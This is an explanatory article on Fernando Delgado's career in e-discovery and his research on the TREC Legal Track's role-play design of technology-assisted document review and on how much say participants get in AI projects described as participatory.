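# Fernando Delgado: career and research in legal AI and participatory design

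## Who is Fernando Delgado, and is he a lawyer?

Fernando A. Delgado is an American legal technologist and information scientist who studies how people without technical training can take part in designing artificial intelligence. He is executive director of AI solutions at Lighthouse, a US company that handles electronic evidence for corporations and law firms, and he holds a doctorate in information science from Cornell University. For most of his career he has worked on how to find the documents that matter to a lawsuit among the millions that a large organization keeps. Lawyers are his clients and often his design partners, but nothing in his published biographies suggests that he is a lawyer.

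### Discovery, document review and participatory design

Discovery is the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. Most cases depend on it, because both parties use the documents to decide whether to settle or go to trial. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) cites the shareholders' case against the energy company Enron as an example. Internal records and emails found in discovery supported the charge of deceptive accounting, and Enron's directors and co-defendant banks, auditors and law firms paid into a $7.2 billion settlement fund.

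E-discovery extends the same duty to electronic records such as email, and is also the name of the industry that does this work. The most laborious phase is review, which *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes as picking out the documents in a collection that meet criteria the opposing party has usually set. Lawyers traditionally did this by reading every document. Large companies and government bodies now hold petabytes of data, and in 2012 the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, urged the legal profession to stop relying on reading by eye.

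Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses machine learning to sort the documents. Lawyers first mark a sample as relevant or not. An algorithm then learns which words, phrases, clusters of ideas and metadata (such as a document's date or sender) tend to go with each label, and classifies the rest. Litigators first encountered TAR in a research setting in 2008 and first used it on a live case in 2012. By 2015 an influential group of judges was recommending it for cases with large volumes of documents. A civil litigator today has to know enough about TAR to advise a client on whether to use it and to defend that choice before a judge.

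Not all lawyers welcomed the change. Delgado and colleagues report a fear that junior litigators will lose the review work that used to train them. Other critics object that technical staff, who do not have lawyers' ethical duties to clients, will start to influence legal decisions. Delgado has spent his career among such staff, so it is relevant whether he is a lawyer himself.

The other half of his work draws on participatory design, a tradition in which the people affected by a technology help to design it, with attention to who holds power. It began with Scandinavian projects on corporate technologies that stood to change workers' conditions and skills. Early practitioners thought that designers were modeling workplaces from a distance and missing what workers knew but had never written down. So they built mock-ups and prototypes with workers, who could criticize them without knowing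 any programming vocabulary. Delgado and colleagues quote a line from the field's literature, "you can't just add users and stir", meaning that inviting people to take part achieves little if they and the designers have no common language.

Researchers had used participatory design in legal discovery before Delgado did. In the 1990s, Jeanette Blomberg, Lucy Suchman and Randall Trigg used shared prototypes to study the clerical work of litigation support staff, who scanned and indexed paper documents. TAR instead automates a judgment that trained lawyers used to make, and Delgado and colleagues found no earlier study of it in the research literature on how people work with computers.

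### His degrees and professional standing

*Fernando Delgado*, a 2026 profile in Chambers' directory of lawyers and the advisers who work with them, has the fullest list of Delgado's degrees: a BA and an MA in linguistics from the University of Illinois, Urbana-Champaign, an MS in information systems from DePaul University, an MS in organizational management from The New School, and his PhD from Cornell. A Lighthouse press release (2024) lists the same degrees except the one from DePaul. Neither list includes a law degree.

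The career section of Delgado's Chambers profile mentions no law degree or admission to the bar. This is stronger evidence that he is not a lawyer than a gap in a biography would usually be, because Lighthouse supplied the section to present him to lawyers and included details such as the languages he speaks. The two professional bodies Lighthouse names are the Association for Computing Machinery and INFORMS, an operations research society. One heading on the page could mislead a quick reader because it lists the US federal courts among the "jurisdictions" in which he is expert, but the text beneath it describes advice on technology and AI and doesn't mention appearing in court.

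Chambers lists him under litigation support, a category for professional advisers, and ranks him in Band 3 for e-discovery across the United States (Band 1 is the highest). The one strength it reports is his understanding of "products and workflows". *An Uncommon Task*, which Delgado co-wrote, describes him as a former "legal technologist".

Linguistics is relevant to this work because whether a memo falls within a request for documents depends on what its words meant to the people who wrote it, and a keyword search is a crude way to find that out. When Lighthouse (2021) announced its purchase of H5, the firm where Delgado had started out, its chief executive named linguistics, along with data science and machine learning, as the means of modernizing document review.

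### H5, from 2005

H5 opened in San Francisco in 1999 and sold technology-assisted review (TAR) and e-discovery services to law firms and corporate legal departments, according to *H5*, an entry in Stanford CodeX's index of legal technology companies. Delgado began his industry career in 2005 and stayed for more than a decade, working as a data scientist, team lead, engagement manager (running projects for clients) and head of an organization. *An Uncommon Task* lists these roles but describes the employer only as "an electronic discovery firm". Other biographies, including the Federation of American Scientists' *Fernando Delgado*, name H5. The Org's *Fernando Delgado*, an entry in an online directory of company staff and a weaker source, adds the title of principal consultant and says that he advised on TAR projects.

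The division of labor in litigation determines what someone without a law degree does. A senior litigator is responsible for the response to a discovery request, so their idea of relevance is the one that counts. The e-discovery firm has to understand that idea well enough to apply it by machine across a collection too large for the litigator to read. This requires skill in drawing out what the lawyer means and turning it into something a classifier can learn. In *An Uncommon Task*, a short summary of the longer paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Delgado (2022) writes of a "cohort of cross-disciplinary experts" who learned to translate between computing and law. He does not put himself in that cohort, but the phrase fairly describes his job.

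The work also introduced him to his later research subject. In 2008 and 2009, H5 entered a team in the TREC Legal Track, a research exercise that the US standards agency NIST hosted from 2006 to 2011 to test ways of automating document review. Delgado contributed only marginally to the team and had no part in organizing the exercise. Years later, as he watched AI spread into policing, criminal justice and human resources, he grew curious about how the Legal Track had brought machine learning into civil litigation. He and his co-authors disclose this history in the resulting paper. Because he once worked for a firm that took part, he has a conflict of interest in writing about the exercise, though his distance from the organizers makes it a mild one.

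### The Cornell doctorate

By 2020 Delgado was a doctoral student at Cornell and had published a research plan, *Sociotechnical Design in Legal Algorithmic Decision-Making*. He proposed to explain how machine learning became a solution that US judges accept in civil litigation. He was interested in the timing, because civil courts had accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) years before the public controversy over risk-assessment software in criminal cases, where a score can affect a defendant's liberty. He planned one in-depth case study of how lawyers and computer scientists experimented together, and hoped that other professions with high-stakes decisions could learn from it.

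He soon drew on the same material to propose policy. In *A National Program for Building Artificial Intelligence within Communities*, Delgado (2021) asked the incoming Biden administration to set up a program at NIST for applied AI research in places such as hospitals, city governments and social services. AI researchers and local practitioners would lead each project jointly, and the practitioners would eventually run the system. He estimated that the program would cost $28 million over four years: $2 million a year for each of three projects, plus $1 million a year in overhead. Unlike data-science contests on platforms such as Kaggle, the projects would examine how people used a system in practice as well as how accurately it performed.

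Delgado and Levy made a broader argument in *A Community-Centered Research Agenda for AI Innovation Policy*, objecting that American AI policy treated the technology mainly as a matter of national defense and that only 13% of the National Science Foundation's research funding went to applied research. Both pieces cite law and medicine as proof that researchers and practitioners can build working systems together. However, the legal precedent is an unreliable guide for a poorly funded clinic. *An Uncommon Task* concedes that the Legal Track took a great deal of time and money over several years, and that most communities could not afford something similar without support. The grants in Delgado's memo would cover part of that cost, but they would not reproduce another advantage of the Legal Track, where litigators and computer scientists often met as professional equals.

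Delgado's description of his research shortly before he finished suggests that his dissertation, *Participation and Transparency in AI System Design and Integration*, covers how people who are not technologists take part in AI design and how AI techniques can be made clear to them. Lighthouse (2025), which gave the title, wrote that the work "broke new ground", but this is praise from an employer, not an independent assessment. He probably earned the degree in 2024. A biography from that February lists him as a candidate, and by August 1 Lighthouse was writing that he had "recently" earned it.

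Two published studies come from Delgado's years at Cornell. One is the history of the Legal Track. The other, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023), surveys how much influence people have in AI projects that claim to include them.

His co-authors on the two studies have different specialties. Karen Levy, at Cornell, studies the social, ethical and legal sides of data-intensive technologies. Solon Barocas, of Microsoft Research and Cornell, works on the ethics and governance of automated decisions. Qian Yang, also at Cornell, designs AI systems for knowledge work; according to *Qian Yang*, a Schmidt Sciences fellowship profile, one of her designs made pathologists working with AI 30% more accurate at diagnosing cancer. Delgado's biographies do not name any of the three as his doctoral adviser. The survey's remaining co-authors are Stephen Yang of the University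 of Southern California and Michael Madaio of Google Research.

The Federation of American Scientists says his research has been supported by the McNair Scholars Program, the MacArthur Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation. Some of this money went to his senior colleagues or to the university. For example, the Russell Sage Foundation gave Levy, Barocas and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg $170,554 for *Case Studies in the Governance of Automated Decision-Making*, a project on how institutions adopted automated decisions in kidney allocation and civil discovery. Delgado's Legal Track paper acknowledges Russell Sage funding and deals with civil discovery, so it very likely came out of that project.

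MacArthur's support was even broader. The foundation gave Cornell's AI policy initiative $900,000 in 2017 and $750,000 in 2020, both as flexible funding, according to its grants page, *Cornell University Information Science Department*. In the Chambers profile, Lighthouse also names the National Science Foundation as one of Delgado's funders and presents the grants as recognition of "significant contributions". It is more accurate to say that Russell Sage and MacArthur, at least, paid for a research group in which he worked.

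### Lighthouse

Lighthouse completed its purchase of H5 in August 2021 and took on about 250 H5 employees. Delgado was not among them, because he had left H5 for Cornell before the sale. The Org says he joined Lighthouse in 2022 as director of AI and analytics. A personal connection to Lon Troyer may explain the move better than the purchase does. Troyer had run professional services at H5 and joined the Lighthouse executive team at the time of the sale. He spoke for the company when it promoted Delgado in 2024 and when Delgado won an award in 2025. Neither man said in these announcements how Delgado came to be hired.

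For a time he was both a doctoral candidate at Cornell and director of AI and analytics at Lighthouse. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Yang and Delgado, 2024), a summary of the survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists both positions. Lighthouse says he had been leading the launch of a generative AI product since early 2023, so his commercial work overlapped with the survey, which appeared that October with Cornell as his affiliation. He continued his academic work for a while after that. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, lists him on its project page *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* as a speaker in a 2024 seminar series on participatory methods, with a June session on the Legal Track study.

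Lighthouse promoted Delgado to senior director of AI and analytics on August 1, 2024. Lighthouse (2024) still used that title in a conference notice in November, and by August 2025 he was executive director.

Delgado spent more than ten years in business before his doctorate, but Lighthouse has not always presented his career in that order. In the Chambers profile, the company wrote that he "built a distinguished academic career" before joining Lighthouse and left out H5, which makes him look like an academic who later went into business. In the 2024 press release, it credited him with 19 years of experience in developing alternatives to manual document review, a figure that is correct only if the count starts in 2005 and includes his time at Cornell.

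In August 2025 the legal research company vLex named Delgado to its Fastcase 50, an annual list of people it regards as innovators in legal services. Lighthouse called him executive director of AI and analytics when it announced the award. Chambers' editors used the same title in 2026, but Lighthouse used "AI Solutions" instead in the text it supplied for their page.

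## What did he find when lawyers helped to design AI for document review?

Delgado found that litigators shaped AI for document review far more than outsiders usually shape AI, largely through role play. *An Uncommon Task*, his history of the TREC Legal Track, describes how computer scientists searched for documents in invented lawsuits. Delgado and colleagues argue that lawyers were co-designers of the technology. A lawyer proposed the exercise, and other lawyers wrote the tasks, coached the teams and judged the results. The authors make no claim about how well technology-assisted review (TAR) works in lawsuits today.

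Delgado and his co-authors worked from 102 documents and seven interviews. Of the documents, 76 are the Track's own: the rules for each round, the coordinators' annual reports, memos in which lawyers looked back on what had gone wrong, and papers by the teams. The other 26 are research articles and legal commentary. The interviews, held in June and July 2021, were with coordinators, including everyone who had done that job for more than one round. The coordinators were therefore recalling events from ten or more years earlier, while the teams and most of the lawyers appear only through what they wrote at the time. Nobody involved in the Track called it "participatory design", and Delgado and his co-authors say they are applying that label in hindsight.

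### A search through 20 million emails

The Track grew out of *United States v. Philip Morris*, a racketeering case that the Justice Department brought during the Clinton administration. Philip Morris sent the government a 1,726-paragraph request for documents, and the National Archives had about 20 million White House emails to search. A keyword search returned roughly 200,000 of them. Twenty-five archivists and lawyers spent six months reading those, which left no time to search or even sample the other 19.8 million.

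Jason Baron, the agency's director of litigation, concluded that keyword searches returned many irrelevant emails and missed an unknown number of relevant ones, which he later called "dark matter". He recalled in *The TREC Legal Track* (2007) that he also found little research on which search methods would serve lawyers better. In late 2004 he approached Ellen Voorhees, who ran NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series in which research groups test search methods on the same collection. He also recruited Douglas Oard, a text-search researcher at the University of Maryland, and the Sedona Conference, a legal think tank that could find volunteer lawyers.

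### From keywords to role play

For the first round, in 2006, the coordinators used nearly seven million documents that tobacco companies and research institutes had handed over in lawsuits by state attorneys general. Lawyers from the Sedona Conference invented five complaints, one of which accused a fictional tobacco company of placing its products in films and television shows that children watched. They then wrote document requests for each complaint.

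Baron and his colleagues also played opposing counsel and negotiated a keyword query for each request. For documents about product logos at events in California, the defense proposed three search terms and the plaintiff countered with a longer list of synonyms and abbreviations. The coordinators used the agreed queries as a baseline. Six institutions submitted 31 sets of results, and 35 volunteers judged 32,738 documents.

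No automated entry beat the baseline. However, 32% of the known relevant documents turned up in the entrants' results but were missed by both the agreed keywords and an expert human searcher. Baron thought lawyers should take notice, though his fellow coordinators warned against reading much into one year's data. *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2018) later described the main task's results from 2006 to 2008 as "unexceptional".

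Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as relevant. Requests for documents are often vague, and one volunteer in 2006 used a dictionary to decide what an "event" was. A lawyer's view of what matters also changes as the case develops. Litigators need to find nearly all the relevant documents, whereas someone searching the web is usually happy with a few good results.

The coordinators responded with an interactive task in 2007, and in 2008 they added the Topic Authority, a senior litigator who defined relevance for each request. The role copied the way an e-discovery firm works for a senior litigator in a real case. Each team received the documents, the complaint and the request several weeks before the deadline. It could combine software and human reading as it liked, and could question the Topic Authority about the scope of the request. After the teams submitted their results,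 law students or professional reviewers judged a sample of documents using the Topic Authority's written guidelines. Teams could appeal any judgment to the Topic Authority, who made the final decision. In 2009 the coordinators added a collection of about 850,000 emails and attachments from Enron, because the tobacco files contained few emails.

After the 2009 round, the litigators who served as Topic Authorities complained bluntly that teams had no systematic plan for defining relevance, that some did not know what to ask, and that others seemed more interested in testing a favorite technique than in finding the documents. They advised teams to explore the collection early and to bring example documents to the conversation. Delgado and colleagues conclude that the litigators were training the technologists as well as the software.

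The teams agreed that time with the Topic Authority helped. In 2010, teams from the universities of Waterloo and Buffalo blamed their low recall partly on having too little of that time. The organizers had less contact with the legal profession outside the exercise, and Prism Legal's *Understanding the TREC Study and Making It More Useful*, a practitioner's commentary on the 2008 results, called for more dialogue between them.

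### How the Track kept score

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 relevant documents, and a team returns 7,500 documents, of which 6,000 are relevant. Its recall is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%, and its precision is 6,000 out of 7,500, or 80%.

The F measure combines the two. Its usual form, F1, is their harmonic mean:

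F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.69

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a team cannot score well by neglecting one of them. If 1% of the documents in a collection were relevant, a team that returned every document would have 100% recall and 1% precision. The ordinary average would be about 50%, but F1 would be about 2%.

The coordinators connected these numbers to legal duties. Recall stood for completeness, because requests commonly ask for "all" documents on a subject, and precision stood for the cost of reading irrelevant ones. They put recall first. But F1 weights the two equally, so a team with 80% recall and 60% precision would also score 0.69, even if a litigator would much prefer its results. Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*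 that the 2009 teams were aiming for the highest F1, so the scoring did not quite match the coordinators' priority.

Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many relevant documents a large collection contains. TREC usually judged only the documents that at least one team had returned and treated the rest as irrelevant. In the example, if all the teams together had found only 8,000 of the 10,000 relevant documents, the team with 6,000 would appear to have 75% recall instead of 60%.

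To correct for this, the coordinators also sampled the documents that every team had rejected. If there were 100,000 of these, and lawyers found 20 relevant ones in a random sample of 1,000, the estimate would be 2,000 missed documents, which brings the total back to 10,000. With a sample that small, the estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be from about 1,200 to 3,100. It is still much better than assuming that the teams missed nothing. Searchers' own confidence is a poor substitute for sampling. In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack describe, paralegals believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20% on average.

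Judges also began to use the terms recall and precision. In 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, wrote that if a party challenged the use of TAR before him, he might care less about the science behind the software than about whether it had achieved high recall and precision.

### The human reviewers' mistakes

The Track needed people to label documents so that it could score the machines. When the Topic Authorities checked those labels at the end of the 2009 round, they were shocked by "flagrant errors" and warned that human review might be more flawed than the profession realized. According to Delgado and colleagues, this changed the case for automation, because lawyers who had turned to computers to handle the volume of documents now also had reason to doubt the accuracy of human review.

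Maura Grossman, a litigator who had been both a Topic Authority and a coordinator, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at Waterloo, made that case in their 2011 article in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*. They compared five sets of results from the 2009 round, four by Waterloo and one by H5, Delgado's employer at the time, with an estimate of how well the Track's human reviewers would have done if they had read the whole Enron collection. They based the estimate on the samples that the reviewers did read.

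| Subject of the request | TAR: recall / precision | Human reviewers: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% / 91.2% | 75.6% / 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% / 88.4% | 79.9% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% / 69.2% | 25.2% / 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents (H5) | 76.2% / 84.4% | 36.9% / 25.5% |
| Fantasy football and gambling | 76.1% / 90.7% | 79.0% / 89.0% |
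| Average | 76.7% / 84.7% | 59.3% / 31.7% |

TAR's advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but its advantage in average recall was not statistically significant. On football, a subject that needs no specialist knowledge, people did as well as the machines. TAR saved a lot of labor on every topic, with its teams reading an average of 1.9% of the collection.

Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had wrongly rejected. They judged that 65% of the rejections were plain mistakes, such as rejecting an email that asked a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues. Another 31% came from misreading the guidelines, and only 4% were open to argument. These were their own classifications, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entries, so neither was a neutral judge.

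### Criticism of the 2011 article, and the replies

Lawyers used the article to defend TAR in court. Federal judges cited it in decisions from 2012 onward, and a list kept by Grossman and Cormack includes an Irish High Court judgment that summarizes the article. Critics objected that lawyers and judges were relying on it too heavily.

Bill Dimm, who has written on the theory of predictive coding (TAR based on machine learning), pointed out that the article covered only the best systems. Courts were relying on it to approve products that might be very unlike them. Grossman and Cormack had acknowledged choosing the two of eleven teams most likely to beat manual review, and they had tightened their statistical test to allow for the choice. Dimm noted that the stricter test makes the result more secure for those two teams but provides no evidence about the others. Cormack replied in *An extract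 from a letter to ACEDS from Gordon Cormack*, addressed to an e-discovery association, that the critics had read the article selectively. He added that Waterloo's method was an early form of continuous active learning, in which the software keeps learning as people review, and that he and Grossman had since shown it to be superior to other kinds of TAR. This defends the method but rather supports Dimm's point, since a result for a superior method does not apply to inferior ones.

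Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020), practitioners who use predictive coding in almost all their cases, made a longer criticism in *Humans Against the Machines*. They argued that the 2011 article did not show machines outperforming people, because people had helped the machines. They are right that a person had read every document Waterloo submitted, but Grossman and Cormack had never hidden this and had defined TAR as an interplay of humans and computers. The criticism applies better to readers who took the article as proof that software could do the job alone.

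The critics also had new data from a real case in which lawyers rechecked the documents that the software had selected. They reported that this raised precision from about 81% to 96% with little loss of recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021) found an error in the calculation. They also objected that the experiment compared software with software plus human checking, and so did not test manual review. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) admitted the error and published corrected figures. Human checking had raised precision from 77.8% to 86.0% and lowered recall from 75% to 71.6%. They still considered the checking worthwhile, especially for keeping sensitive documents out of an opponent's hands, though the opponent might well disagree.

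Generative AI has since reopened the argument. In June 2026 Keeling, by then writing for the law firm Redgrave, reported a test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, against 64% for a 24-person team using older machine learning, as Cameron noted in *Gen AI TAR*. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, replied that the comparison was unfair because human reviewers could remove documents only from the older system's results. When human reviewers screened both, the older system found 64% of the relevant documents and the generative tool 59.5%. Without human screening, the figures were 97.2% and 88%, though the older system would have returned about three-quarters of the collection. They concluded that the two were comparable. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest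 in the outcome, because they invented continuous active learning.

Their reanalysis also makes it harder to distinguish human error from disagreement. The reviewers in the Redgrave test rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman write that such disagreement does not make either side unreasonable, and that no assessor is infallible. Some of the "errors" of 2009 may also have been differences of opinion with the Topic Authority, although the fantasy football email is hard to explain that way. Delgado and his co-authors titled their discussion "Debunking Human Review as the Gold Standard" and did not cite the 2020 criticism. The evidence supports the narrower claim that human review is fallible and that good TAR can match or beat it.

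### Why it worked, and whether it would work elsewhere

Delgado and colleagues give three reasons for the Track's success: the role play let each profession learn from the other, the coordinators kept the task as messy as real litigation, and the idea came from a lawyer with a problem to solve.

The Track's history gives the first reason some support. In 2006, without Topic Authorities, no entry beat the agreed keywords. In 2008, with them, H5 reached 62% recall and 81% precision after reading only 7,992 of 6.9 million documents. But the teams, methods and scoring had also changed, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from talking to lawyers. Waterloo's success in 2009 owed a good deal to software that Cormack had first developed to filter spam. A single case can show that close collaboration is possible and how people organized it, but not that it caused the result. The authors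 also chose this case partly because it had turned out well.

Keeping the task realistic was too expensive for most communities to copy. Delgado and his coauthors add that researchers have little incentive to spend years on one profession's problem when their own field rewards other things. The third reason is equally hard to reproduce, because Baron ran litigation for a federal agency and could get a meeting at NIST, where the two professions then met as equals. People subject to an automated decision, such as one about welfare benefits, seldom have that access or equal standing.

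The Track also benefited from existing rules of evidence and professional duty, which already described what a proper document review should achieve. The computer scientists therefore did not have to invent a standard, and judges could eventually say whether the results were good enough. Delgado and his co-authors doubt that a simulation would mean much in a field without such rules. Even in law, approval of one technique does not automatically extend to the next. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported in January 2026 that no authority had yet declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents to hand over, more than a decade after courts accepted TAR.

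Delgado discloses that he played a marginal part in the 2008 and 2009 rounds but does not name H5, so readers would not learn from the paper that he had worked for one of the two teams whose results made the case for TAR in 2011. Others can check his account against the Track's public records, but naming the firm would have helped readers to judge it.

The most serious limitation that Delgado and his coauthors concede is that no public-interest groups took part on behalf of the ordinary people who sue or get sued, and who may lose a case if a search misses the right document. The professional reviewers whose work TAR would automate took part only as labelers, not as designers, and their mistakes became an argument for replacing them. Unlike the early Scandinavian projects, which brought in the workers themselves, the Legal Track gave power to senior litigators and very little to anyone below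 them.

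## How much say do people get in AI projects called participatory?

People usually get very little say. Delgado and colleagues surveyed 80 projects for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and concluded that in most AI projects researchers describe as participatory, people give their opinion once, on a system whose purpose someone else has already settled. The TREC Legal Track would be an outlier among them, because litigators spent years shaping the task itself.

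A note on the survey's first page credits Delgado, Stephen Yang, Michael Madaio and Qian Yang with equal contributions. The same four had already published a short workshop paper in 2021. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* analyzed 56 papers and proposed five questions to ask of any project, the fifth being how it distributes power. By 2023 they had widened the search to 80 papers and turned the question of power into a separate scale. Both papers report 12 interviews and include the same remark from one interviewee, so the interviews probably took place in 2021 or earlier.

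### Four questions and four modes

The framework comes from nine traditions of thinking about participation, which disagree with one another. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, people rank options that experts have drawn up. Deliberation theorists object that people change their minds as they learn more and so should talk before they vote. Participatory designers want people to help create the options.

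Delgado and colleagues looked for the questions that all nine traditions answer, and found four:

- Why is participation needed? It may produce a better system, or it may simply be right to include the people whom the system will affect.
- What is on the table? People may influence one feature, or the purpose of the whole project.
- Who is involved, and who chooses them?
- What form does participation take?

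They then considered each question under four modes of participation. Designers *consult* people by asking for their preferences. They *include* people by letting them discuss options that someone else has defined. They *collaborate* with people by creating possible designs together. Stakeholders *own* a project when they decide both the outcome and how to reach it.

Suppose a county plans to use AI to screen applications for housing benefit and pick out those that need a closer check. In this invented case, the grid might look like this:

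| | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | To make the application form easier to use | To bring the tool closer to claimants' values | To agree on what the tool is for | To give claimants control of a system that affects them |
| What is on the table? | The wording of letters and screens | A choice among three sets of rules drafted by the county | The data the model uses and the score that triggers a check | Everything, including whether to use AI |
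| Who? | Claimants whom the county picks | Claimants whom a tenants' group helps to find | A panel of claimants that stays for the whole project | A claimants' association, which decides who else takes part |
| What form? | One survey | A meeting to discuss the county's options | Workshops that produce new designs | Regular meetings that set the agenda and make the final decision |

A real project can span more than one column. For example, the county could run collaborative workshops with claimants, but only about the wording of its letters, so claimants would have no influence over who gets checked. The grid is useful mainly because it makes such mismatches easy to see.

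Delgado and his co-authors offer the grid as a way to describe projects, including the many that fall between collecting preferences and overturning existing power. They do not hold that every project should aim for ownership. In the benefits example, there is good reason to be cautious about ownership because the county also answers to taxpayers and the courts and could not simply hand its duties to an association. But the grid is not quite neutral, because they call ownership "the most substantive form of participation".

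### What the 80 projects offered

To see where real projects fell, Delgado and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, and the proceedings of leading AI conferences. They kept papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods and left out those that only called for participation or criticized it. Two of the researchers coded the papers against the grid and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and twelve accepted. Seven worked at universities, three in industry, one at a nonprofit and one in the public sector.

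| Question | What the projects did | Number out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Aimed to improve the user's experience | 80 |
| Why? | Aimed to match the AI to stakeholders' preferences and values | 52 |
| Why? | Aimed to let stakeholders shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| What? | Let stakeholders shape the interface | 80 |
| What? | Let stakeholders shape the model | 8 |
| What? | Let stakeholders reject AI as a solution | 0 |
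| Who? | Had project leads choose the participants | 74 |
| Who? | Found participants through an established relationship with a community | 6 |
| Who? | Kept community members involved from start to finish | 3 |
| What form? | Asked for preferences or values, for example by survey or role play | 68 |
| What form? | Met the same people more than once | 18 |
| What form? | Discussed the plan for participation with stakeholders early on | 0 |

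Shaping the model could mean helping to choose the information it uses, the goal it is trained to meet, or the cutoff score for assigning a case to a category. In the benefits example, nine out of ten projects would have let claimants comment on how the county explained a decision but not on how the software reached it.

The count for rejecting AI is zero partly because of how the search worked. If residents had talked the county out of using AI, there would have been no AI system to write a paper about. Delgado and his co-authors acknowledge that these were "AI projects" by definition, so the figure doesn't measure how often people stop a system. The coders could also count only what each paper mentioned, and some papers may have left out meetings.

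Delgado and his coauthors acknowledge that they may have missed work in journals, reports from policy institutes, and projects that used different terms, so their figures are best read as describing published computing research up to 2023. They interviewed researchers but none of the people who had taken part in the projects, which is a notable gap in a study of how much say participants get. They also did not measure whether participation made the systems better.

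### Why researchers settle for less

Many of the interviewees wanted to give people more power but felt unable to. In companies, senior managers set the targets, and one interviewee spoke of having to "fight more with management" to get stakeholders' interests included. In government, legislators had sometimes already required an AI tool, so only how to use it was open for discussion. The law could also exclude people. A researcher on social welfare pointed out that children had a stake in the system but could not legally make decisions about it.

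University researchers needed to publish quickly, and some projects had to fit into a single semester. One researcher had planned a project over several years, hoping to find money for it later. When such funding doesn't arrive, participants can lose a relationship they have put their own time into.

Participants' time was scarce too. One interviewee, a researcher who worked on allocating resources, said that people could not vote a hundred times a day on where each item should go. The same researcher regretted having started with the people who were easy to contact, which left out those whom the project most wanted to help. Another interviewee called full participation impossible because it would mean someone coming to the office and making every decision, until "they don't have a life to live". Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, and they are right because even ownership does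 not require attendance at every meeting.

### Three kinds of proxy

Researchers often dealt with these constraints by using a proxy, a person or model that stands in for the stakeholders. Delgado and colleagues found three kinds of proxy.

Some projects used human stand-ins. One asked teachers to play the part of children while designing a robot. Another hired actors to play patients for a health counseling bot. One interviewee turned to colleagues at a technology company who shared a background with the intended users. A stand-in may be wrong about the group or represent only part of it. Patients disagree with one another, and an employee of a technology company may have little in common with poorer people of the same ethnicity or age.

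In other projects, design specialists interviewed stakeholders, explained the technology to them and told the engineers what they had learned. This helps people who have never thought about how a model works, but the specialists may amplify some views and omit others. It also keeps stakeholders and engineers apart. "I hardly got to talk to them at all," one interviewee said of the participants. In the Legal Track, by contrast, the technical teams questioned the senior litigators directly.

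The third kind of proxy is a model trained on people's preferences, which then votes on their behalf. It can make thousands of decisions without further input from them, but the preferences it has learned may go out of date. In the resource-allocation project, many people's priorities had changed by the end of the training sessions. Someone might at first want resources nearby, then start to care about poverty elsewhere after comparing cases. The researcher compared the work to "trying to hit a moving target". The workshop paper describes a model that would keep voting for an unspecified period, even if the person it represented had changed their mind.

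Designers have long used human stand-ins and go-betweens to represent participants. Using a trained model for this is new, and the model is the hardest of the three for participants to correct because they may never learn how it voted on their behalf.

### Is a little participation better than none?

Several interviewees thought even limited participation was worthwhile. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation does harm. Researchers may take people's time and knowledge and give nothing back. A token exercise can strengthen those who already have power, and it can take the place of a more serious one.

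The interviewees compare two hours of contact with none, and they are probably right that two hours is better for a question about screen design. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that involving frontline users can improve performance and reveal risks that developers miss. Delgado and his co-authors instead compare a token exercise with the fuller participation it might displace, and they also consider what an organization may claim after holding such an exercise. Their data cannot settle the disagreement because they did not follow what happened to participants or systems afterward.

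Later work on American public agencies provides some evidence for the harm. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied 22 documents about three systems. One was a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. According to an evaluation, those consulted were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents list the families whose records feed the tool as participants, so professionals had stood in for them. Affected families had told other researchers that they objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger, but Pandey and Saxena found no official record that the county had considered this objection as a design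 issue.

In Detroit, Tawana Petty and other campaigners told the city council that police facial recognition was racially biased, but the council still extended the contract for it in September 2020. After years of organizing, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". *The Right to AI* (2025) also warns that repeated consultation without results can wear people out. These cases show that consultation can shield an agency from criticism and exhaust participants, but not that people would have had more influence without it.

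### Practice since 2023

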